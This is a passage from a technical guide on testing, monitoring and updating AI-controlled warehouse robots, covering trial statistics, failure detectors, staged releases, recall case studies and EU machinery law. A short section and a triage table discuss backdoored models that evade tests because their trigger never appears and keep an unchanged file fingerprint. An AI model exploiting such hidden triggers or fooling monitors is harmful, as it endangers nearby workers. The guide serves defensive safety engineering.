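A team can combine many simulated runs with a few real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a method called SureSim that uses matched pairs of real and simulated trials to work out how much the simulation adds. When the simulated and real results were only weakly related, adding simulated runs didn't make the estimate any more precise, so thousands more would not have replaced real runs. Simulation is a good way to find failures and reject bad versions early, but the team still has to measure success rates and forces on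 real robots.

### Measuring more than success on the test floor

The manufacturer can build a small copy of a warehouse with real shelves and a padded dummy instead of a person. The team should switch between the old and new versions of the model in random order. If version 7 runs on Monday and version 8 on Tuesday, new gripper pads or brighter sunlight could cause a difference in behaviour that has nothing to do with the model. The person who judges each run also shouldn't know which version is controlling the robot.

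Here are invented results for the two versions:

| Measure | Version 7 | Version 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy boxes picked | 70% | 88% | At least 85% |
| Ordinary boxes picked | 95% | 94% | Above 90% |
| Longest stopping distance | 15 cm | 15 cm | At most 16 cm |
| Closest approach to the dummy | 42 cm | 31 cm | At least 37 cm |
| Highest force on a shelf | 62 N | 64 N | At most 80 N |
| Highest gripper speed | 0.90 m/s | 0.97 m/s | At most 1.0 m/s |
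| Times a person had to step in, per 100 jobs | 1.4 | 1.6 | At most 2.0 |
| Overweight boxes refused | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Recoveries after dropping a box | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | At least 16 of 20 |

Version 8 does the job better, but it passes too close to the dummy and lifts boxes it should refuse, so the team shouldn't release it. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation.

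The team needs the worst result as well as the average for each safety measure, because one close pass can injure somebody. Both versions should do the same number of runs, since more runs give the arm more chances to produce an extreme result. The team should measure stopping distance with the heaviest permitted box at top speed, and test recovery by causing faults, such as unplugging a camera halfway through a job.

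### Running the new version silently

A test floor can't reproduce every customer's warehouse, so before release the manufacturer can run version 8 alongside version 7 on some working robots, with the customers' agreement. Both versions receive the same live inputs, but only version 7 controls the arm. The middleware should deny version 8 permission to send motor commands, so that a programming mistake can't give it control of the arm.

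If the fleet does 10,000 jobs a day, 20 of the 400 robots would do about 3,500 in a week. If the versions disagree by more than 3 centimetres within the first second of 35 of those jobs, the team can recreate those 35 situations in simulation or on the test floor.

Silent running has the same weakness as replay, because version 7's movements determine what the camera records next. Disagreements soon after the start of a movement are therefore the most informative. Running both versions at once also takes more memory and computing power, which could slow down version 7. If the robot doesn't have enough to spare, the team can save the inputs and run version 8 on another computer overnight.

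### How many trials are enough

Suppose version 7 succeeds 95% of the time and version 8 only 90%. In 20 trials of each, the team would expect 19 successes and 18, and a difference of one could easily be luck. The number of trials that each version needs is approximately:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.95 and 0.90, and p̄ is their average, 0.925. Using 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, counting differences in either direction. Using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The result is about 435 trials per version, or 870 in total. At five minutes each, these would keep one robot busy for 72.5 hours. Detecting a drop from 95% to 85% would take only about 140 trials per version.

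To support a "must stay the same" line, the team has to show that any drop in performance is smaller than the stated limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect a drop. If both versions really succeed 95% of the time, ruling out a drop of 5 percentage points takes about 300 trials of each. With that many trials, an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing, and a version that has dropped by 5 points has a 2.5% chance.

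Checking many measures also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The team can set a stricter threshold for each measure, or use new trials to retest any measure that raises an alarm.

Trials can miss rare failures even if the robot passes every one. If a robot fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So after 300 failure-free trials, a manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 jobs a day, that could still mean up to 100 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failure-free trials, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each. A manufacturer can't realistically prove by trials alone that a robot controlled by an AI model will almost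 never hit somebody, so the robot still needs an independent safety controller.

### Stopping a test early

When one version is much better, the team may not need all the planned trials. But if it applies an ordinary test after every trial and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises above 5%, because each test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. *Sequential tests* account for these repeated checks.

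In Snyder and colleagues' STEP method, the team first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate. STEP spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials and calculates in advance which pairs of success counts differ enough to stop testing. If the two versions had 12 and 5 successes after 15 trials each, for example, the team would look up that pair to see whether to stop or continue.

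The researchers applied STEP to the towel-folding results, for which they had run 50 trials per version. STEP needed only 19 to 23 trials per version to confirm the improvement in success rate from 56% to 92%, depending on the maximum number of trials they had set. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. In a simulated task where one model never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time, STEP needed 225 trials per model, while the alternatives needed 329 and 417.

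Small differences still take many trials to detect. In another experiment, a robot put a carrot on a plate 68% of the time in one setting and 59% in a more cluttered one. After 100 trials in each, the researchers could not tell with any method whether the difference was real. They estimated that they would need to allow up to about 500.

STEP records only success or failure, so a robot that completes 90% of a job gets the same score as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test for graded scores, such as progress or smoothness, on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with an evidence value of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies that value by:

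1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)

Here r_new and r_old are the two scores, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets using earlier trials. For a 5% error rate, the team concludes that the new version is better if the value reaches 20. If the new version scored 0.5 higher every time and ξ stayed at 0.5, the value would grow by a quarter with each pair and pass 20 after the 14th. To look for a decline, the team can swap the two versions. In the researchers' tests, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than testing in fixed batches.

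Stopping early saves time on the main comparison but leaves less evidence about rare dangers. After 20 trials without a failure, the team can say only that the failure rate is probably below about 14%. It should therefore set a separate minimum number of trials for the safety measurements.

### What testing can still miss

A backdoored model can pass all these tests if its trigger never appears in them, as the studies of hidden triggers showed. Running 435 trials instead of 50 doesn't help if none of them includes the mug the attacker chose as the trigger.

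Rare situations are hard to test even without an attacker. Suppose one job in 2,000 involves a torn box with its contents hanging out. A random sample of 435 jobs has only about a 20% chance of including one, but the fleet would meet about five a day. The team can add torn boxes to the test floor, but only if somebody thinks of them. Past incidents and requests for human help are good sources of such cases.

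Customers' settings also interact with new versions. Five settings with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations. Testing 16 well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of values, so it could reveal that version 8's wider swing hits the posts when the shelves are close together and the robot parks at an angle. It might still miss a problem that needs three particular values at once. The team can copy the settings from each customer's site into the simulator, but a customer may change them after the update.

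### When a security fix can't wait

Suppose somebody publishes a way to take over robot 217's navigation software, and fully validating the fix takes three weeks. Waiting would leave 400 robots open to attack, but releasing the fix untested could make all of them brake late on the same morning. Neither choice is always safer, so the manufacturer has to compare how easily an attacker could reach the flaw with how much the fix might affect the robots' movement.

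To allow time to complete the tests, the manufacturer could temporarily block the affected network connection or lower the safety controller's speed limit. If neither would stop the attack, it may have to take the robots out of service.

Separating safety-related code from the rest makes the decision much easier. If the flaw is in the navigation software and the safety controller runs on its own computer, the fix can't change the stop zone or the speed limit. The team can confirm that the safety software's fingerprint is unchanged, test the protective stop on a few robots, and run a day of replay, simulation and floor tests. The robots might still get stuck or deliver to the wrong bench, but the protection against the worst physical risks is the same as before. Without this separation, the team would have to repeat the safety tests for every urgent fix.

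The manufacturer should also keep security fixes separate from new models and features. If it bundles the navigation fix with version 8 of the VLA, customers have to accept the closer passes and missed refusals to get the fix.

The separation is incomplete if the safety software shares a processor with the navigation software, because a fix that uses more computing power could then delay a stop. Separation is also harder in a two-legged robot like the one in the Siemens test cell, because a security fix for the computer that runs its balancing software could make it fall.

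If the flaw is in the safety controller itself, the manufacturer has to repeat the full tests of the protective stop. Until the tests are finished, it has to keep people away from the robots or switch the robots off. Keeping the safety controller small and off the network makes such a flaw less likely and the tests shorter.

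## Detecting changed behaviour in robots already at work

Version 8 of robot 217's VLA could pass every test and still behave differently in a customer's warehouse, where the boxes are dirtier and the aisles narrower than on the test floor. The manufacturer therefore has to keep checking after release. A *runtime monitor*, a program that checks one robot's behaviour while it works, can react to a bad movement within seconds. Records from many robots can reveal changes too small to notice on any one of them, but often only after days.

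### What a monitor can compare

A monitor on robot 217 could make three comparisons:

| Comparison | Example of a mismatch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Command and plan | The order names shelf 14, but the planner sends the base to shelf 16 | A wrong order that the planner follows correctly |
| Plan and motion | The arm is 4 centimetres from its predicted position | A bad plan that the arm carries out accurately |
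| Motion and normal records | A pick that usually takes 8 seconds takes 13 | A harmful movement that resembles ordinary ones |

Comparing the robot's planned motion with its actual motion works like the residual test for sensors, and it can catch a slipping wheel or a jammed joint. It helps less with the VLA, which outputs only the next short stretch of movement. If the VLA directs the arm to the wrong box, the arm follows its commands exactly and the monitor detects no mismatch. Researchers have therefore built detectors that estimate whether an AI-controlled movement is going wrong.

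### Detectors for AI-controlled movements

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small neural network that turns a VLA's internal numbers into a failure score. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs, then tested it on new tasks. In simulation, a failed run of a new task scored higher than a successful one 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a real Franka arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, no detector they tried exceeded 64% on new tasks. They suspect that the real tasks failed in more varied ways.

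A manufacturer may not have many failed runs to learn from. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors only on successful runs. Their system, FAIL-Detect, gives a high score to camera images, joint readings or movements that differ from those in successful runs. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% on four simulated tasks and about 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. These averages use the best of several scoring methods in each test, so a team that has to choose one method in advance should expect lower accuracy.

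An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. Robot 217 may pick up a box in a new colour without trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the model is also uncertain how to move. It measures uncertainty by having the model generate many possible next movements from the same image. Uncertainty is low if the movements fall into a few clear groups, such as passing a post on the left or on the right, and high if they are scattered.

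The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real-world ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The table shows the average results with two kinds of threshold. The last two rows apply those rates to the example fleet, assuming 500 of its 10,000 daily jobs fail.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 91% | 72% |
| Successful runs wrongly flagged | 35% | 16% |
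| Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run | 30% | 47% |
| Failures caught per day in the fleet | 455 | 360 |
| False alarms per day in the fleet | 3,325 | 1,520 |

Most alarms in the fleet would be false with either threshold. A team couldn't sensibly stop the robot for every alarm, but they could have the arm slow down and take another picture. The rates for robot 217 could also be quite different, because Römer and colleagues used models trained for one task each, not a large VLA.

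The alarm times don't show how much warning staff would get. If a pick may take up to 20 seconds, an alarm at 30% of that time comes after 6 seconds, which is too late if the box slipped at second 4. *FailureSpot* (2026) measures the delay between failure and alarm using recordings in which researchers marked the frame where each robot first clearly went off task.

Other recent work tries to make detectors easier to build or more robust. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no data from failed runs. It checks whether the VLA's internal numbers look normal and whether each new stretch of movement agrees with the one before. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains detectors on deliberately altered examples to help them cope better when conditions change.

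### Setting the alarm threshold

A detector's score is useful only if the team knows how high it may go before the robot should react. SAFE, FAIL-Detect and FIPER all use *conformal calibration*, which sets the threshold from recorded successful runs. A simple version has three steps:

1. Record 99 successful runs of the approved version.
2. Find the highest failure score in each run.
3. Sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold.

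If the robot then makes another successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if its score is in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

With n recorded runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. A small number of runs can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. Römer and colleagues had 10 runs for each real task, so they couldn't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11. Scores tend to change during a run, for example when the gripper closes, so researchers often use a threshold that varies with time.

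The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. It also holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, which they may no longer do after an update. For example, if version 8 holds the gripper at a new angle and this raises the score of every successful run, the false-alarm rate climbs above 5%. If the scores fall instead, the detector misses more failures, and staff may not notice because they are getting fewer alarms.

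Alarm thresholds set under one set of conditions may not work under another. In *SAFE*, thresholds set on familiar tasks gave more false alarms than intended on unfamiliar ones in three of five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues set thresholds under normal conditions, then gave a real robot either a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it or a towel in a new colour. Some detectors then flagged most of the robot's runs, including nearly all the successful ones. In simulation, the old thresholds still worked well after the researchers moved a camera by 10 centimetres. None of these tests involved a software update, but a new model can change the detector's scores in the same way.

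The team must therefore recalibrate the monitor for version 8, and retrain it if it uses the VLA's internal numbers. But if version 8 swings the arm closer to people and still delivers the boxes, those runs count as successes, and the recalibrated monitor will treat the closer swing as normal. So the limits on distance, speed and force should stay fixed when the team recalibrates the failure score.

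### Sending an update to a few robots first

In a *staged release*, the manufacturer sends an update to a few robots and widens the release only if their behaviour stays acceptable. Suppose version 8 goes to 20 of the 400 robots. The team should choose both old and new machines from several sites. The other 380 serve as a comparison. If protective stops increase in both groups, the cause is more likely to be a busy sales week than the update.

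The 20 robots work 10 hours a day and together make 4 protective stops a day on average. Version 8 has a fault that raises the average to 6. A single day's count won't reveal this, because even at the old average the group would make 6 or more stops on about one day in five.

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day:

S = max(0, S + x − 4.93)

S starts at zero, and x is the number of stops that day. The team subtracts 4.93, which is (6 − 4) / ln(6/4), because a day with that many stops would be equally likely whether the average was 4 or 6. Days with fewer stops lower S, but never below zero, so a quiet month can't offset a later problem. The alarm goes off when S reaches 10.

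| Day after the update | Stops | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.35 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.42 |
| 7 | 5 | 6.49 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.56 |
| 9 | 7 | 11.63 |

Here the alarm comes on day 9, about average for a fault of this size. If nothing had changed, there would be a false alarm roughly once a year, assuming the stops are independent. A lower alarm level would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

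If all 400 robots had received version 8 at once, their daily stops would have risen from about 80 to 120. The daily total normally varies by only about 9 stops either way, so the team would probably have noticed within a day, but every robot would have been running the faulty version.

For a small rise like this one, staging cuts the total time spent running the faulty version only by about half, from 4,000 hours (the full fleet for one day) to 1,800 hours (20 robots for nine days). Staging helps much more with a severe fault. If version 8 makes the arm hit a shelf in the first hour, the manufacturer has to stop 20 robots instead of 400.

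The manufacturer can widen the release in steps, perhaps from 20 robots to 100 and then to 400. Each step should last long enough to reveal the smallest change the team cares about. Widening this release after three days would probably have spread the fault to more robots. With 100 robots, the same proportional rise would take two or three days to detect.

A drop in protective stops can also be a bad sign. If an update makes the scanner miss people, the robot may stop less often and appear to have improved. The team should keep a second sum to detect decreases, and count stops per hour worked in case the robots become busier.

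### Records that link a movement to its cause

An alarm tells the team that something has changed, but finding the reason takes good records. Suppose robot 217's gripper hits a shelf post at 14:03:07. The log should let an engineer connect that moment to:

- the command, a pick from shelf 14, and its sender, the fleet manager
- the steps that the planner produced
- the software version and the fingerprint of the VLA that was running
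- the settings, including an arm speed that somebody raised from tablet 6 the previous afternoon
- the joint positions, motor currents and camera images around the moment of contact

Without the settings entry, the team might blame version 8 for a change that a technician made. The clocks must also be synchronised, because if the arm's clock runs half a second ahead of the safety controller's, the log may show the robot stopping before it hit the post.

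Keeping everything takes a lot of storage. Recording 20 four-byte readings 1,000 times a second fills about 2.9 gigabytes in a 10-hour day, before any images. The robot can hold full detail for the last few minutes and save it permanently when a stop or collision occurs. It should also save a random sample of ordinary jobs, because an arm that swings slightly wider every time may never cause a stop or collision.

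An intruder who controls the main computer may try to erase the evidence. Each log entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a change to an old entry can be detected. The intruder could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the robot should also send its latest fingerprint to another computer every minute. The intruder can still write false entries after the takeover, so the safety controller needs its own log of speeds and stops that the main computer can't alter.

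The team can replay the recorded inputs from just before the collision through versions 7 and 8. If both produce the same swing, the update probably isn't the cause. Replay can't show how the rest of the movement would have gone, so the team next puts version 7 on an affected robot and version 8 on a healthy one, with people kept away. If the problem moves with the software, the update is the likely cause. If it stays with the robot, the team should inspect the hardware. Only the software should change during the swap, because if a technician also cleans the camera, nobody will know which change helped.

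### Telling an attack from a fault

The pattern across robots often narrows down the cause:

| Possible cause | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Starts at the restart, on updated robots at several sites | Run the old version on the same robot |
| Wear | Grows slowly on one robot, often with rising motor current | Replace the suspect part |
| Changed site | Affects every robot in one warehouse, whatever its version | Look for new shelves, lighting or floor coating |
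| Attack | Unknown senders, altered files or unexplained connections | Compare file fingerprints and the logs of several computers |

These patterns can mislead. An attacker might act on the day of an update so that everyone suspects the update, or slow one robot's messages so that the robot seems worn. An attack through the camera leaves no false sender in the log, and a backdoor leaves the model file's fingerprint unchanged. The team can look for an object or phrase that appears in the images from every incident, then remove it and see whether the behaviour stops.

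If the cause remains unclear, it is safer to preserve evidence as if an attack had happened. Staff should copy the logs and files before they restart or reinstall anything, because a technician who immediately restores version 7 may fix the robot but erase the only trace of how somebody got in.

### Limiting, stopping, isolating and rolling back

The manufacturer can limit the robots before it knows the cause, for example by lowering the safety controller's speed limit or taking away one kind of job. After an empty car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, drove onto a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather and map restrictions the same day and began a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*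 (2026) reports that Waymo also kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix for a separate problem, in which cars had driven onto closed highways in at least 13 incidents.

Limits are enough only if the team knows which situations are dangerous. If robot 217's arm reaches towards people for no known reason, the manufacturer should *stop* every robot with the same version. If somebody may be sending false commands, the manufacturer should also *isolate* the robots by disconnecting them from the network. It should stop them first, because a disconnected robot can keep moving but can't receive a remote stop command. The manufacturer then has to replace any keys that an intruder could have copied.

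A *rollback* can remove a fault quickly, but it can also create new dangers:

- The old version may bring back a security flaw, so the robot may refuse to install it or have to stay off the network.
- The old software may misread newer files. If version 5.3 stores speeds in millimetres per second and 5.2 expects metres, a setting of 1,000 becomes absurd.
- The hardware may have changed. A model trained for the old gripper could push a longer one into the shelf.
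- The restart itself may be unsafe. Robot 217 should put down its box and fold its arm first, and a two-legged robot should be sitting or hanging from a support.

A rollback is also an update, so sending it to all 400 robots at once carries the risk that staging was meant to avoid. When people are in immediate danger, the manufacturer can stop the whole fleet, try the old version on a few robots and then restore the rest. It can prepare by practising a rollback before every release, with the new version's maps and settings still on the robot.

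Someone also needs the authority to act at any hour. The manufacturer could let any shift engineer stop the fleet but require two people to restart it. It should write down in advance what triggers each response. For example, a CUSUM alarm might halt the release, while one unexplained contact with a person would stop every robot running that version.

### Tesla's October 2021 update

Carmakers' recall filings give detailed accounts of updates that went wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla describes to the US road-safety regulator a driver-assistance update that made cars brake for no reason. Claims Journal (2021) identifies the update as version 10.3 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta, which still needed a human driver.

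Tesla sent the update to its early-access group late on Saturday, 23 October. Customers began reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both.

By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. When a car woke from certain standby modes, two of its chips didn't communicate properly. The software that processes video then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated wrong speeds for nearby vehicles. Tesla tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. The company received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

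The response was fast, but the first stage included 11,728 cars, and customers found the fault. A smaller first stage might have exposed fewer people, but it might also have taken longer to produce enough reports. The fault depended on what the car had been doing before it drove off, so a test that always began with a freshly started car could have missed it. Robot 217's tests should therefore include waking from standby.

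Switching off emergency braking in Tesla's cars ended the false stops, but it also meant the cars would not brake automatically in a real emergency. Their drivers could still brake. Robot 217 has no driver, so if its protective stop triggers without cause, the manufacturer should take the robot out of service and leave the stop switched on.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In late 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo describes the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it hadn't caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users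 would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as being in the way and needing to move.

To find the fault before release, Waymo would have needed to run the whole system in a scene with a stopped school bus, because the component that misbehaved wasn't the one that had changed.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, its monitoring picked up the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of these events and found the cause. On 30 October, 38 days after the first event, Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

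People outside the company also noticed. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one case in September, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. In one of the Austin cases, a student was still in the road. The filing doesn't show how much these reports helped Waymo's engineers, but a robot maker needs to give bystanders an easy way to report what they see. The time and the robot's number would be enough to find the matching log.

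The school bus violations also show why the team should count failures per opportunity. Waymo released the software widely soon after a new school year began, when more buses were on the road, so the number of violations could have risen even if the software had not changed. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would compare the versions more fairly.

The violations continued after the fix, and at least one had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) cites preliminary findings from US accident investigators that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, without a crash. Returning to older software might not have prevented this, because the car acted on a wrong answer from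 an authorised person. An engineer who had only the car's position and speed could easily have mistaken this violation for the original fault.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to notice and report the car, so Waymo's own count of violations per school bus encounter would be stronger evidence.

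## What law and standards require manufacturers to show

Tesla and Waymo explained their faults to a US regulator after the cars were on the road. In the European Union, a robot manufacturer also has to prepare evidence before it sells the machine. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The first published version set the changeover for 14 January 2027. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved the end of the old directive to 20 January, and EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says the new rules start that day.

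The manufacturer has to assess the robot's risks and design it to meet the safety requirements in Annex III. It must then declare that the robot complies, put the CE mark on it and keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. Authorities may ask for the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. Neither term clearly covers a VLA's weights, because the regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand.

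The regulation covers warehouse robots such as robot 217. It excludes household appliances that fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, so it probably doesn't cover robot vacuums. It also excludes machines specially designed for the military or police. The 400 robots already at work don't need a new assessment on 20 January, but an identical robot that the manufacturer first puts on the EU market in February has to meet the new rules.

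### Connections, software and settings

Point 1.1.9 of Annex III deals with "protection against corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate interference with the machine's hardware, software or data. It contains several duties:

- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Hardware that gives access to safety-critical software needs adequate protection, and the machine must collect evidence when somebody interferes with it.
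- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether or not the person had permission.

The regulation doesn't define "adequate" protection or require digital signatures.

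Point 1.2.1 requires the control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and a lost wireless connection must not create a hazard. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither an operator nor the machine itself may then change settings in a way that could be dangerous.

The table applies these duties to the example fleet:

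| Duty | Input or change on robot 217 | What the manufacturer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Connections don't create hazards (1.1.9) | Tablet, service port, Bluetooth setup, fleet manager | Tests in which each one sends bad commands and the safety controller still limits the robot |
| Protect critical software and data (1.1.9) | Safety settings, and the map if it keeps the robot away from a loading dock | A list of these files and the signature check for each |
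| Show the software needed for safety (1.1.9) | Software updates | Version numbers on the robot's screen |
| Collect evidence of changes (1.1.9) | A new VLA, or a speed raised from tablet 6 | Log entries with the old and new versions or values |
| Withstand foreseeable attacks (1.2.1) | Middleware messages, cloud key service | A threat model and the results of attack tests |
| Prevent dangerous settings (1.2.1) | Speed raised from 1.0 to 1.8 metres per second | A speed cap that the tablet can't change |
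| Stay safe without a wireless link (1.2.1) | A technician driving by tablet | A test in which the tablet loses its signal and the robot brakes |

Point 1.2.1 probably covers a misleading sign on a shelf, because it also requires the control system to withstand "intended and unintended external influences". Point 1.1.9 doesn't seem to apply, because the sign isn't a connected device.

### What the robot has to record

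Point 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and of each version of the safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover five years from each upload. If the manufacturer releases four updates a year, that is about 20 versions per robot, which takes up almost no storage.

Manufacturers have to provide for a second record if software performs a safety function on a machine that has "self-evolving behaviour" and works with varying levels of autonomy. They have to enable recording of data about the software's safety decisions and keep the data for one year. This record could take much more space than the first. Saving 1 kilobyte ten times a second for ten hours a day produces about 131 gigabytes a year, without any images.

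Both records exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine complies. A manufacturer that wants to find out why an arm hit a shelf will probably need the fuller logs described earlier.

### Machine learning in safety functions

Under the regulation, self-evolving machines must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct them to keep them safe. For robot 217, the list of approved places and the independent limits on the arm would help show that it meets these requirements.

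It isn't clear whether the VLA counts as self-evolving, because the regulation doesn't define the term. The manufacturer trained the VLA with machine learning, but its weights stay fixed between updates. The regulation's introduction excludes software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out certain programmed functions, but a VLA with fixed weights doesn't fit that description well.

If a machine-learning system performs a safety function and counts as self-evolving, an outside body has to take part in its assessment. That body might examine a sample design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. For a robot like 217, with a conventional safety controller, the manufacturer can normally carry out the assessment itself. So keeping the VLA out of the safety functions makes the robot easier to approve as well as easier to update.

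### When a change counts as a substantial modification

Some changes are so significant that whoever makes them takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. The regulation calls this a *substantial modification*. All four of these conditions have to be true:

1. Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it goes on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
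3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or it needs extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose a warehouse's engineers bypass robot 217's speed cap, and the robot needs a second laser scanner connected to the safety controller to be safe at the new speed. The warehouse operator legally becomes the manufacturer and has to assess the robot again. On a plain reading, this applies even if the operator doesn't install the scanner, because the test is whether the robot needs it. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

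Version 8 of the VLA would probably not be a substantial modification if the manufacturer had planned for new models. According to the regulation's introduction, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees. The introduction doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be. An authority can check very little in a plan such as "We will improve the AI model", but it can measure whether the arm keeps a stated minimum distance from people. If a planned update makes the robot unsafe, the manufacturer still has to correct, withdraw or recall the robot.

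### The draft standard for protection against corruption

Manufacturers can find out what "adequate" means from *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that does something else has to show that its own solution works.

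CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) is the draft of EN 50742, which deals with point 1.1.9 and parts of 1.2.1. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, accepted comments until 27 February 2026. In June the standard was still unpublished, so following it gave no presumption of compliance.

The draft offers two routes. In the first, the team gives each safety function a security level from 0 to 3, based on how easily an attack could succeed and how serious the harm would be. The team may not lower the level by arguing that nobody would want to attack the robot, but it may consider the skill an attacker would need. Relying on that is risky if AI tools keep making difficult attacks easier.

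| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of people, programs and devices | Check it | Check it | Check each one individually |
| Stored safety software | Check for changes at start-up | Also check periodically | Use cryptography for both checks |
| Origin of new safety software | No requirement | Check at installation | Check a cryptographic signature at installation |
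| Messages | Check for changes | Check for changes | Use cryptography to reject altered or replayed messages |

Level 0 is for completely isolated safety systems and adds no requirements. Robot 217's safety controller wouldn't qualify, because a technician can connect a service laptop to it. The controller might need only level 1 if an attacker would have to open a panel and turn a switch. At level 1, a checksum, a short number calculated from a file, would be enough to check the software. But a checksum has the same weakness as the hash in Unitree's updates, so the manufacturer would be wise to use signatures anyway.

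The second route uses IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. One part covers how a company develops secure products, and two others set requirements for complete systems and their components. The draft selects some of these requirements for a machine's safety functions, mostly at security level 2, which is meant to resist simple deliberate attacks. It omits all the confidentiality requirements, presumably because someone who only reads a robot's data can't make it move.

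The draft has gaps that matter for AI-controlled robots. Its logging rules cover changes to safety software and settings, so they may not cover a new VLA that has no safety function, although point 1.1.9 refers more broadly to software installed on the machine. The draft also covers the robot's connection to a cloud service but not the service itself, which is where Shark and Unitree failed to check who owned which robot.

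A manufacturer can also use a certificate from an approved EU cybersecurity scheme to gain a presumption of compliance with points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, but only for the requirements the certificate covers.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, also added cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer has to assess and deal with security threats that could affect safety. Like EN 50742, the standard doesn't cover other security problems, such as stolen camera footage.

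### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

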